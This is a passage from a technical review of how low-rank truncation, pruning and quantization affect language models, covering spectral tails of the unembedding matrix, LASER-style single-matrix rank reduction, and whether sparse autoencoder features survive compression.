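Acharya and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they took concept directions from the unembedding matrix. For the past tense, for example, they subtracted the row for "walk" from the row for "walked" and averaged such differences over many verbs. In four models, these directions had Gini deviations of +0.05 to +0.10, compared with −0.07 to −0.12 for random pairs of tokens. The rows for a concept therefore differ mostly along strong directions, which truncation keeps.

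Truncation can remove most of a concept's effect even when two tokens' rows differ mostly along a direction it keeps. A change in the residual stream moves the gap between the tokens' scores, known as logits, by the dot product of that change with the difference between their rows. Suppose the row difference has a component of 0.8 along a strong direction, which truncation keeps, and 0.6 along a weak one, which it discards. Then 64% of its squared length is along the strong direction. If the change in the stream has components of 0.28 and 0.96 along the same directions, 92% of its squared length is along the weak one. The gap moves by 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96, or 0.80. Without the weak direction it moves by only 0.22, so truncation removes 72% of the concept's effect.

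Acharya and colleagues also argue that the strong directions encode grammar and the weak ones encode concepts. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a word's part of speech from either the strongest or the weakest tenth of the directions. In six of eight models, the strongest tenth gave better results, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In both Qwen 2.5 models they tested, the weakest tenth did better, by 1.4 and 1.9 points. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest tenth did better on English text, but the weakest tenth did better on Chinese text.

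These differences are small, considering that the strongest tenth holds 26% to 40% of the variance and the weakest only about 2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest tenth gave 62.5% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for random subspaces of the same size. All the directions together gave 78% to 86% across the eight models. Grammatical information is spread over the whole spectrum, so truncation would probably remove some of it along with any concepts in the tail.

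If grammar sits mostly in the strong directions, changes in the weak directions should disturb a model's fluency less. Acharya and colleagues tested this by pushing the residual stream along only the strong part or only the weak part of each concept vector. For one size of push in Gemma-2-2B, the strong part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the weak part by 1.8%. They found a similar difference in two Llama models, but in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-3B the weak part raised perplexity at least as much as the strong part. They also chose which push sizes to highlight after seeing the results, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

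### Removing the tail of the unembedding matrix

Deleting directions is a more direct test than locating concepts. Weilun Xu (2026) did this in ten models in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. The models were seven sizes of Pythia, EleutherAI's open research family, plus Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu sorted the input singular directions of the unembedding matrix into twenty bands of 5% each, then replaced the part of the final vector in one band with its average over 512 calibration documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length along random directions.

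Changes in the weakest band moved the logits less than random changes did, as its small singular values imply. But they changed the predicted probabilities and raised the loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) several times as much as the random changes did. They changed the model's top choice in 25% to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

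The reason is the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. It divides e raised to a token's logit by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and they depend mostly on the differences among the logits of the few tokens that have a real chance of coming next.

Weilun Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. If the logit of "cup" is 0.2 higher and every other token has negligible probability, "cup" has a probability of 55%. Lowering the logit of "cup" by 1 and raising that of "glass" by 1 cuts this to 14%, although the squared distance between the old and new logits is only 2. If instead 50,000 implausible tokens each move by 0.1, half up and half down, the squared distance is 500, yet the probabilities hardly change.

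If δ_t is the change in the logit of token t, p_t its probability and N the number of tokens, two sums over pairs of tokens capture the contrast:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t<t'} (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\, p_{t'}\, (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2$$

D is the squared distance the logits move, after subtracting any shift they all share, and it weights every pair of tokens equally. F approximates the change in the prediction when the δ_t are small, and it depends almost entirely on pairs of likely tokens. A direction has a small singular value when the vocabulary as a whole differs little along it, but the few likely tokens may still differ a great deal.

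Weilun Xu found that concepts do lie in the directions that truncation discards. The weakest band contains 5% of the directions but several times that share of the squared difference between the rows of the two most likely tokens. Most of this excess applies to common tokens in general, and a smaller part is specific to the context. The change in the prediction per unit of logit movement stayed within about a factor of two of the random value for most bands and rose steeply only over the weakest few.

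The damage was very uneven across documents. In the median document, changing the weakest band raised the loss by no more than a random change did. The 10% of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for between 63% and 115% of the total excess. A figure above 100% means that, across the remaining documents taken together, random changes raised the loss more than changing the band did. Excess loss appeared mainly where the weakest band held more than 5% of the difference between the two leading candidate tokens. Zhu and colleagues similarly saw perplexity jump on a few blocks of Wikipedia text, although they truncated matrices inside the layers. Distinctions in the tail therefore decided which predictions failed, but these were distinctions between pairs of competing tokens in particular sentences, not concepts that a model loses everywhere.

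Weilun Xu then cut the rank of the unembedding matrix itself by 5%, 10% and 20%, without retraining, and compared three ways of choosing what to remove. Plain truncation removes the directions with the smallest singular values. Consequence-ranked truncation uses calibration text to estimate F for removing each singular direction, then removes the directions with the lowest F. Whitened truncation removes the subspace whose removal changes the logits least on calibration text, and that subspace does not have to follow the original singular directions.

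| Truncation of the unembedding matrix by 20% | Rise in loss compared with random truncation |
|---|---|
| By singular value | 0.11 to 1.24 nats more |
| Consequence-ranked | 0.07 to 0.28 nats less |
| Whitened | In nine of ten models, even less than consequence-ranked |

Loss computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. An extra 0.11 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.1, and an extra 1.24 nats by about 3.5. Plain truncation did worse than random truncation in every model at every cut size, even though it moved the logits less in all cases except the 5% and 10% cuts to Llama-3.1-8B, where it moved them slightly more.

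The success of whitened truncation shows that much of the tail can be removed safely. At the 20% cut, between 47% and 63% of the subspace it removed lay in the weakest fifth of the directions. The harm came from deleting that whole fifth without checking which parts the model used. In late layers, the residual stream varied 1.5 to 6.6 times as much along the weakest band as the band's size would suggest, so small weights were being multiplied by large inputs. The tail is still no more valuable than the strongest directions, since removing the strongest band raised the loss at least as much as removing the weakest in nine of the ten models.

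Weilun Xu notes that other researchers have reported little harm from similar cuts. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) found task accuracy largely unchanged after removing the smallest 5% to 15% of the unembedding's singular values, and Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the top-ranked tokens mostly kept their places after a comparable removal. When Weilun Xu repeated Hu and colleagues' removal in Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary web text, the original top token stayed first in only 47% of documents, compared with 68% under random removals of the same length. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Task accuracy can also stay stable if the right answer usually leads by a wide margin, because the damage affects close choices.

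The row contrasts that Acharya and colleagues measured lay in the strong directions, which seems to conflict with Weilun Xu's result. Acharya and colleagues averaged over many word pairs, which keeps what the pairs have in common, such as the past tense, and cancels what is particular to each pair, whereas Xu measured the difference between two specific candidates in one sentence. Broad distinctions may therefore lie in the strong directions, while finer choices between similar candidates depend more on the tail. The two studies also prepared the unembedding matrix differently before computing its spectrum, so confirming this would require a direct comparison on the same tokens.

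### Are small singular values noise?

For the matrices inside the layers, the case for discarding small singular values often rests on the idea that they are noise. Random matrix theory gives this idea a testable form. If an m by n matrix, with m no larger than n, has independent random entries of standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values fall between

$$s\sqrt{n}\left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad s\sqrt{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

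For a 768 by 3,072 MLP matrix, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 times s√n. Singular values above or below this range suggest that training has shaped the corresponding directions. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, and no singular value can fall below that, so the test cannot detect learning in the directions with the smallest singular values.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, first posted in 2024, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow applied this test to BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. In several MLP matrices they found singular values both above and below the random range. They also compared each input singular direction with the directions along which the matrix's inputs varied most. In one expanding MLP matrix of BERT, the singular directions with the largest and smallest singular values had overlaps above 0.5 with these input directions, while those in the middle had much smaller overlaps. In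 Pythia, the overlap for the smallest singular values appeared only late in training.

In such matrices, the middle of the spectrum looks more like noise than the tail does. This fits the harm from removing the weakest tenth of the MLP's singular values. Together with the results for the unembedding matrix, this evidence shows that small singular values can't be assumed to be noise in every matrix. They can be close to noise in particular matrices, and Staats and colleagues found that most attention output matrices stayed close to the random prediction throughout.

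Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar alignment in Llama-2-7B in *SMoA*, a paper on efficient fine-tuning. Their result does not single out the directions that truncation discards, because they define the tail as the singular values beyond the edge of the random range, and these can include unusually large ones. They also did not remove anything from the model.

Staats and colleagues found that removing BERT's smallest singular values did much more harm after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, than before it. They divided the singular values of BERT's matrices, apart from the embeddings, into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time. Removing the smallest values before fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, left accuracy within the normal variation between training runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Removing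 the largest values did severe damage in either order. They suggest that the effect of timing on the smallest values explains why some researchers had found small singular values essential while others had improved a model's answers by removing them.

Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the weak directions. But only the models they truncated before fine-tuning had a chance to recover during it. The same results could therefore appear if the weak directions had always mattered and fine-tuning simply repaired their loss. Briefly retraining the models truncated after fine-tuning would help to separate the two explanations. If their accuracy quickly recovered, the order of the steps would explain much of the difference between the models.

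Studies of newer models differ on which singular values fine-tuning changes. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions mainly enlarged the largest singular values and left the rest almost unchanged. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found changes of at most 0.005, with no concentration at either end of the spectrum, and restoring the original singular values barely affected performance. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training multiplied the singular values by a nearly uniform factor. Replacing the post-trained models' singular values with rescaled ones from the original model barely changed their performance.

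The type of training may matter too. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, concentrated its changes on principal weights, the entries that are largest in a low-rank copy of the matrix. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, mostly avoided these weights and changed small ones. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning, the kind used on BERT, makes most of its changes outside the tail.

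These findings count against the idea that fine-tuning works by resizing the small singular values, but a fine-tuned model might still need its weak pieces. Fine-tuning could turn the output direction of a weak piece without changing its strength, so the matrix would behave differently with the same singular values. Truncation would then delete what the model had just learned. Testing this would require the same removal experiment on larger models, ideally with several tasks to see which abilities fail.

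In *Beyond Variance*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) claim more specifically that factual knowledge lies in directions with little variance. They compressed Mistral-7B by keeping only the half of the directions along which the inputs to its matrices varied most, so they chose what to discard by input variance rather than by the singular values of the weights. Accuracy fell from 54.1% to 42.8% on LAMA, a test that asks models to fill in missing facts, and from 62.3% to 51.5% on MMLU. When they kept the same number of directions but also took account of how strongly the loss responded to each, LAMA accuracy recovered to 50.4%, so some facts evidently depended on directions that a ranking by variance discards.

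However, accuracy also fell on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, from 49.8% to 41.2%. That is a relative loss of 17%, the same as on MMLU and slightly less than the 21% on LAMA. Choosing the directions differently recovered about two thirds of the loss on LAMA and half of the loss on BBH. Facts may depend on the low-variance directions somewhat more than reasoning does, but the difference is too small to explain why a compressed model would lose one fact and keep another.

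## Why does truncation sometimes improve a model's answers?

Discarding weak singular pieces can make a model more accurate. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) nearly doubled the share of factual questions that a model answered correctly by truncating a single matrix. Truncation can help because a weak piece can support a wrong answer more strongly than the right one. This is compatible with the evidence that the spectral tail also holds useful distinctions.

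### Truncating one matrix in one layer

Sharma and colleagues called their method LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. Each truncation has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the full rank to keep. They truncated one matrix, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured the model's accuracy without retraining, then tried another setting. For most tasks they searched only the MLP matrices, but they tried every layer and ranks from 90% down to 1% of the maximum.

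They chose the best cut on 20% of each dataset and reported accuracy on the other 80%. The gains therefore don't come from tuning on the test questions, but the method needs a sample of similar questions with known answers.

The main test used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and CounterFact, a set of about 20,000 facts with three phrasings of each. A typical fact is that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French. The best cut raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. It kept 1% of the rank of the expanding MLP matrix in the last layer, or about 40 of 4,096 directions. Two other models gained much less. Llama 2 rose from 35.6% to 37.6%, and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, rose from 17.3% to 19.3%. The cut hardly compresses GPT-J, because the matrix holds only about 1% of the model's weights.

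GPT-J's training text is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how many training examples mentioned both the subject and the answer of each fact. Answers improved most for the rarest facts. This may be because the model already answered more of the common facts correctly, which left less room for improvement. Even so, the rare facts that GPT-J recovered can't have depended on the 99% of directions removed from this matrix. They must have come from the remaining 1% or from other parts of the model.

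### What the discarded pieces predict

On the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation, the original model had mostly predicted common words such as "the" and "of". Sharma and colleagues then reversed the truncation, keeping only the weak pieces of the matrix. The model now predicted either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as one language in place of another, though they call the evidence for the latter anecdotal. They suggest that different pieces support conflicting answers, and that adding the pieces together produces a common word.

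Two of their other results suggest that much of what this late layer adds works against the right answer on CounterFact. Removing the layer could give better accuracy than keeping its matrix at full rank, though truncating the matrix was better still. Pruning the smallest weights in late MLP matrices also raised accuracy, so the benefit isn't specific to SVD.

Chen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which the MLP has learned that "the" often follows words like "in" and "to", whatever the sentence is about. They gave Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in" and kept 1.25% of the rank of the expanding MLP matrix in its last layer.

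| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| the | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| Spain | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| a | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| southern | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| northern | 2.1% | 4.6% |

When "the" and "a" lose probability, the other words gain it. If truncation had done nothing else, every other word would have become about 2.2 times as likely. "Southern" and "northern" came close to that, but "Spain" became 3.8 times as likely. The lower probability of "the" and "a" explains a large part of the rise for "Spain", taking it to about 18%. The rest of the rise, to 30%, must come from a higher score for "Spain" relative to the other words.

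The original model already had the fact. It continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", and Chen and colleagues note that it predicted "Spain" without truncation when they changed the prompt to "Madrid is located in the country of". Truncation brought out an answer that a better prompt could also have obtained.

### How the generic answer gets into the MLP

To study how this competition arises, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial task. Each sequence contains several copies of a trigger token. Each copy is equally likely to be followed by an answer, which stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences, or by a filler token, which is the same in every sequence. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict what comes next. It can find the answer only by looking back through the sequence, but it can predict the filler from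 the trigger alone.

The trained model gave the filler a probability of about 50%, in line with its training data. Its second attention layer attended to the answer rather than the filler, while its second MLP added the filler whenever it received the trigger. When Chen and colleagues removed that MLP, the model predicted the answer with a probability of about 98%. When they removed the first MLP instead, it mostly predicted the filler. The two MLPs had the same design, so the effect of removing one depended on what it had learned.

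The MLP learns the filler first because every sequence ends with the same trigger, so training strengthens the same association each time the filler follows. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, which spreads its updates over many tokens. For a simplified one-layer model with N possible answers, Chen and colleagues proved that the first training step favours the filler about N times as strongly in the MLP as in attention, given equal step sizes. Pythia learned in a similar order. It could predict "the" after prepositions within about ten training steps, long before it could give specific answers.

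The 98% result looks like an improvement only because the test never counts the filler as correct. In text like the training data, the filler comes next half the time. A model that always assigned the answer a 98% probability would have an average loss of at least 1.97 nats on such text, compared with 0.69 for the original model.

Chen and colleagues use a linear associative memory to address why a generic association would lie in the weak singular directions, which removing a whole MLP doesn't explain. The memory is like the one that stored countries and capitals, except that for every input, the correct output is sometimes a filler. Suppose there are two inputs, each with its own answer, and the filler is correct 30% of the time. Scores of 4.0 for the input's own answer, −7.15 for the other answer and 3.15 for the filler would fit this. If the input vectors are at right angles to each other,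 and so are the output vectors, the matrix has two singular pieces. The stronger, with a singular value of 11.2, holds the difference between the inputs. The weaker, with a singular value of 5.5, holds what they share, including the filler.

| | Right answer | Other answer | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, both pieces | 4.0 | −7.15 | 3.15 |
| Probability, both pieces | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Score, strong piece only | 5.58 | −5.58 | 0 |
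| Probability, strong piece only | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% |

Training keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart because each input's answer is always wrong for the other input, while the filler only has to score a little below the right answer. As a result, the stronger piece ends up holding the difference between the inputs. For Nigeria and Niger, the strong piece instead held what the countries shared, so truncation mixed up their capitals. Truncation therefore helps when the weak piece holds a wrong answer common to both inputs, but not when it holds the distinction needed to answer correctly.

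In a trained transformer with attention but no MLPs, keeping 5% of the rank of one attention matrix improved the predictions only slightly, but keeping 1% ruined them.

### Do the gains carry over?

The best cut for GPT-J differed by task. For CounterFact it was in the last of the 28 layers, but for guessing a person's gender from a short biography it was in the fifteenth. Each cut therefore adjusted the model to one task rather than repairing it in general.

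Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) made the search faster in *Compress to Impress*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original work. They used 100 labelled examples to calculate how the loss would respond to small changes in each matrix's twenty smallest singular values, then tried cuts only in the most promising matrices. They also split matrices into blocks of rows and truncated each block separately. They report gains of up to 24.6 percentage points. In their view, 100 examples are enough because the method mainly adapts the model to the style of the prompts, which is much the same throughout a dataset. This fits the Madrid example, where rewording the prompt had the same effect as truncation.

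In *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) chose the matrix without calculating gradients. They checked whether its weak pieces push the outputs for different tokens in the same or opposite directions. Their search also reached 24.0% with GPT-J on CounterFact. This supports the original figure but doesn't test how general the effect is, because the model, the questions and the kind of cut were the same. They also report success with newer models of up to 57 billion weights.

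They calculate that this search is about 37 times as fast as the original search on average. It still needs labelled data, because they chose the final cut by its accuracy on questions with known answers. It can also miss a better cut. The cut it found raised GPT-J's accuracy on a test of guessing people's professions from 75.6% to 79.1%, while the original search found one that reached 82.1%.

Some of the largest gains may have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. In one task, the model chooses between two labels to indicate whether one statement follows from another. GPT-J scored 37.1% before truncation and 62.8% after the cut that Huang and colleagues found. These scores add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the model had given every question one label before the cut and the other label afterwards. RoBERTa also scored 37.1% before truncation, which makes this explanation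 more likely, though only the individual answers could confirm it.

On the gender task, truncation raised GPT-J's accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5%, but the model's loss on the correct label got worse, from 3.86 to 4.20. Accuracy on this task depends only on which of the two labels is more probable, so it can improve even when the correct label becomes less probable on average.

### Why the same cut helps one answer and harms another

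The effect of a cut on one question depends on the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong one. Suppose the discarded pieces had added d_right to the correct answer's score and d_wrong to its rival's. If nothing later in the model changes these contributions, the new margin is

$$m_{\text{after}} = m_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{right}} + d_{\text{wrong}}$$

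For example, suppose the discarded pieces add 4 to the score of "the" and 1 to the score of any specific word. Removing them lowers "the" by 3 relative to every specific word. In "Madrid is located in", "Spain" goes from 2 points behind "the" to 1 point ahead, and the model now gives the expected answer. In a sentence where "the" is correct and leads a specific word by 2 points, it falls 1 point behind, and the model now makes a mistake. The share of a concept's output that survives truncation can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't include the rival word's score.

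The gains on CounterFact came with small losses elsewhere. Cuts to the expanding MLP matrices raised GPT-J's perplexity on general text from 4.8 to 5.0. Sharma and colleagues report no such trade-off within CounterFact, where a question the model got right after a mild cut stayed right after deeper ones. This can hold only up to a point, since accuracy fell again when they removed 99.95% of the rank.

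Chen and colleagues found both effects on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They kept 2% of the rank of one late MLP matrix and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | One example, before and after | Eight examples, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0%, 66.1% | 82.7%, 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7%, 46.1% | 56.0%, 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6%, 73.6% | 79.7%, 77.0% |

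Truncation helped when the prompt gave little guidance and hurt when it gave more. One plausible reason is that eight examples already steer the model away from generic continuations, so truncation has little to fix. The Instruct model, which was further trained to follow instructions, responded much like the base model. *Small Singular Values Matter* found instead that fine-tuning made BERT far more sensitive to losing its weak pieces, but that experiment truncated nearly all of BERT's matrices, while Chen and colleagues truncated only one.

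Someone compressing a whole model can't cut only the one matrix where a cut happens to help. In *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025), compressing Llama 2 to 90% of its size at a fixed rate reduced its accuracy on NQOpen, a set of factual questions without answer options, from 26.0% to 3.4%. Accuracy on PIQA, where the model chooses between two ways of doing an everyday task, fell only from 78.1% to 67.7%, though guessing would score 50%. With ranks chosen by optimization at the same total size, the model scored 22.1% on NQOpen and stayed at 78.1% on PIQA. Most of the damage therefore came from how the fixed-rate method distributed the cuts rather than how much it removed.

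## Are the most heavily used features damaged most?

The clearest evidence that compression does the most damage to heavily used directions comes from a study of pruning, not SVD. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found that the SAE features that fired most often were the least likely to survive pruning. The size of the effect depends heavily on how they matched features before and after pruning. A study of quantization that matched features differently supports the same conclusion, but suggests that how strongly a feature fires matters more than how often it fires.

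### Survival by firing rate

Borobia and colleagues removed up to 60% of the weights from Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning zeroes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it acts on, and zeroes the weights with the lowest products.

They then trained new SAEs on residual stream vectors from each model, pruned and unpruned, mostly at a middle layer. For each token, these SAEs keep the 64 most active features and set the rest to zero. Each SAE has eight times as many features as the vectors have coordinates, or 9,216 for Gemma 3.

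Borobia and colleagues counted a feature as having survived if it and a feature in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) They sorted the original model's features into fifths by firing rate and counted how many survived in each.

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
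|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent fifth. The pattern was nearly as regular in four more. The other two included cases where pruning destroyed almost every feature.

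Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features hold generic information, such as common patterns of syntax, in weights that many features share. Removing weights almost anywhere would then disturb the frequent features. Rare features would depend on a few specific weights, which pruning is less likely to remove together. This explanation resembles the crowding account, in which concepts are damaged because they share directions with many others. But they did not measure which weights the features share, and sharing could just as well protect a feature, because errors spread over many weights partly cancel out.

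### Did the dictionaries start from the same weights?

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on the same model, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. Yet at low levels of pruning, 50% to 80% of the features matched between the original model and the pruned one. They take this large difference as confirmation that they were measuring real effects of pruning.

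Features surviving pruning can't by itself explain the high match rates. If pruning had changed nothing, the two SAEs would in effect have been trained on the same model, and with different seeds fewer than 4% of their features would have matched. Pruning can't make a model's features more like the original's than they already were. The high match rates must therefore come from something that the two dictionaries shared and that SAEs with different seeds did not.

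The most likely candidate is the random starting weights. Borobia and colleagues do not say that the SAEs shared them, but they used seed 0 as the reference for all their comparisons between original and pruned models. SAEs of the same size normally get the same starting weights from the same seed, and may also get the training text in the same order.

A shared starting point could also explain why rare features matched best. In this type of SAE, a feature's direction gets a training signal only from tokens where it is among the 64 most active features. Training on Gemma 3 ran for 20,000 steps with at least 2,048 tokens each, or about 41 million tokens counting repeats. A feature that fires on one token in ten gets about 4.1 million training signals, while one that fires on one token in 100,000 gets about 410. If 410 signals hardly change a feature's direction, that direction will be nearly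 the same in both dictionaries, regardless of how pruning changed the model.

Two copies of a feature can diverge substantially and still meet the 0.7 threshold. Suppose they start out identical and training turns each by 33 degrees, in unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity is then about 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.70, so they still count as a match. Two random directions in the 1,152 dimensions of Gemma 3's vectors typically have a similarity of only about 0.03.

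This explanation is an inference from the published figures, and Borobia and colleagues do not discuss it. Other work on SAEs makes it plausible. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compares SAEs trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. The effect of the seed may depend on the type of SAE. EleutherAI notes that earlier work found an older type to be quite stable across seeds. That type penalises total activity rather than fixing the number of active features.

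*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more direct evidence that features can stay near their starting points. The share of variance that one SAE reproduced levelled off at 80% after 5% of the training steps and ended at 86%. When it levelled off, most features still pointed close to their random starting directions. That SAE was a different type from those trained on pruned models, and the observation covers early training and does not separate rare features from frequent ones.

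The survival rates also seem too high to measure what a model has kept. Magnitude pruning at 50% raised Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity from 17.7 to 2,583, but 77% of its rarest features counted as surviving. Wanda at 50% raised Gemma 3's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, and 65% of its rarest features counted as surviving. A shared start would be the simpler explanation for these high rates, though the middle layers could also have stayed largely intact while later ones failed.

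A shared start can't be the whole explanation, though. In Gemma 3, survival among the rarest fifth of features fell from 76.0% to 22.5% when magnitude pruning rose from 30% to 50%, so pruning affected the matches. The drop could still fit a shared start if features that were rare in the original model fired more often in the badly damaged one, and so moved further during training. SAE training also gave new directions every 2,000 steps to features that had stopped firing, so a feature that never fired would not simply have kept its starting direction.

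Borobia and colleagues could test this explanation without further training, because they trained at least three SAEs with different seeds in each condition. They could match the original model's seed 0 dictionary with the pruned model's seed 1 dictionary. If the survival rate fell to a few percent, the published rates would mostly reflect the shared seed. They could also compare each feature with its own starting direction to see whether the rare features had moved less.

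### Do surviving features matter more?

If pruning removed only unimportant features, their loss would do little harm. Borobia and colleagues tested this on the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features. For each one, they passed the residual stream through the SAE, set that feature to zero, and fed the reconstructed vector back into the model. They measured the effect on the next-token prediction with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

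The two groups had almost the same effect. In the original Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for the well-matched features and 0.696 for the poorly matched ones. The largest difference in any model was 1.2%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that a feature's survival does not predict its importance.

These figures are surprisingly large for switching off a single feature. The average feature in Gemma 3's dictionary fires on about 0.7% of tokens, so setting it to zero changes nothing on most tokens. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction are a more likely cause. In the original Gemma 3, the reconstruction missed 37% of the variance in the vectors, so feeding it back into the model would change the prediction even with every feature left on. Borobia and colleagues say they compared the result with the "original" prediction. If that means the untouched model's prediction, every measurement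 includes the reconstruction error.

Their other figures fit this reading. After 30% pruning with Wanda, the share of variance the SAE missed fell slightly in both Gemma models and rose slightly in Llama. The effect of switching off a feature also fell in the Gemma models, from 0.695 to 0.268 in Gemma 3 and from 0.907 to 0.684 in Gemma 2, and rose in Llama, from 0.497 to 0.565. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning made the Gemma models spread information over more features and that Llama may have compensated differently, but reconstruction error could also account for all three changes.

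The effects may therefore be equal only because the SAE's errors were the same in both groups, so they don't show that lost features matter as much as surviving ones. A simple control would be to feed the reconstruction back with every feature left on, then measure how much more the prediction changes when each feature is switched off.

### Using the same dictionary before and after quantization

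Duan used the same SAE for the original and quantized models, so he didn't have to match features between two dictionaries. The SAE's starting weights therefore can't make a feature look more stable than it is. He rounded Gemma-2-2B to seven bits, and also tested other bit-widths and a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, with the same survival threshold of 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving |
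|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

The damage grew steadily as the number of bits decreased. At six bits, nearly half of Gemma's features had fallen below the threshold, but none had a correlation below 0.5. At four bits, 55% had fallen below 0.5.

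Rounding the weights to six bits was a second case in which perplexity did not reflect the damage. Only about half of the features survived, but perplexity rose by 4.0% when the model read text in separate blocks of 256 tokens and fell by 3.5% when Duan let the model see up to 2,048 tokens. The uncompressed model's perplexity was high in both tests, at 459 and 46, so these small changes may not carry over to ordinary use.

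In both models, features that fired more often were less likely to survive. This is better evidence than the matches between separate dictionaries that frequent features are vulnerable, but it covers a narrower range. Duan counted only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384 features and 5,688 of Pythia's 32,768. A feature for an obscure person or place could easily fall below that limit.

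Duan found that the best predictor of a feature's survival was its peak activation, the highest value it reached anywhere in the text, rather than its firing rate. At six bits, only 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. For Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%.

A simple model explains why strength should matter so much. Suppose a feature fires on a share f of tokens, always with strength h, and compression adds a random error of typical size s on those tokens only. The correlation between its activity before and after is then

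$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{s^2}{(1-f)\,h^2}}}$$

The correlation stays above 0.9 only if the error is smaller than about 0.48h for a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, or about 0.46h for one that fires on 10%. A hundredfold increase in firing rate therefore barely lowers the error limit, while doubling the feature's strength, h, doubles it. Frequent features are slightly more vulnerable, but the difference is substantial only for features that fire on a large share of all tokens.

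Duan also used four statistics together to predict survival: a feature's rarity, its mean activation over all tokens, its peak activation, and the ratio of the peak to the mean. Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, the predictor ranked the survivor higher 97% of the time in Gemma and 92% in Pythia. Rarity had the largest coefficient, with rarer features predicted to be more likely to survive. Duan warns against reading this as the effect of rarity itself, because the statistics are correlated.

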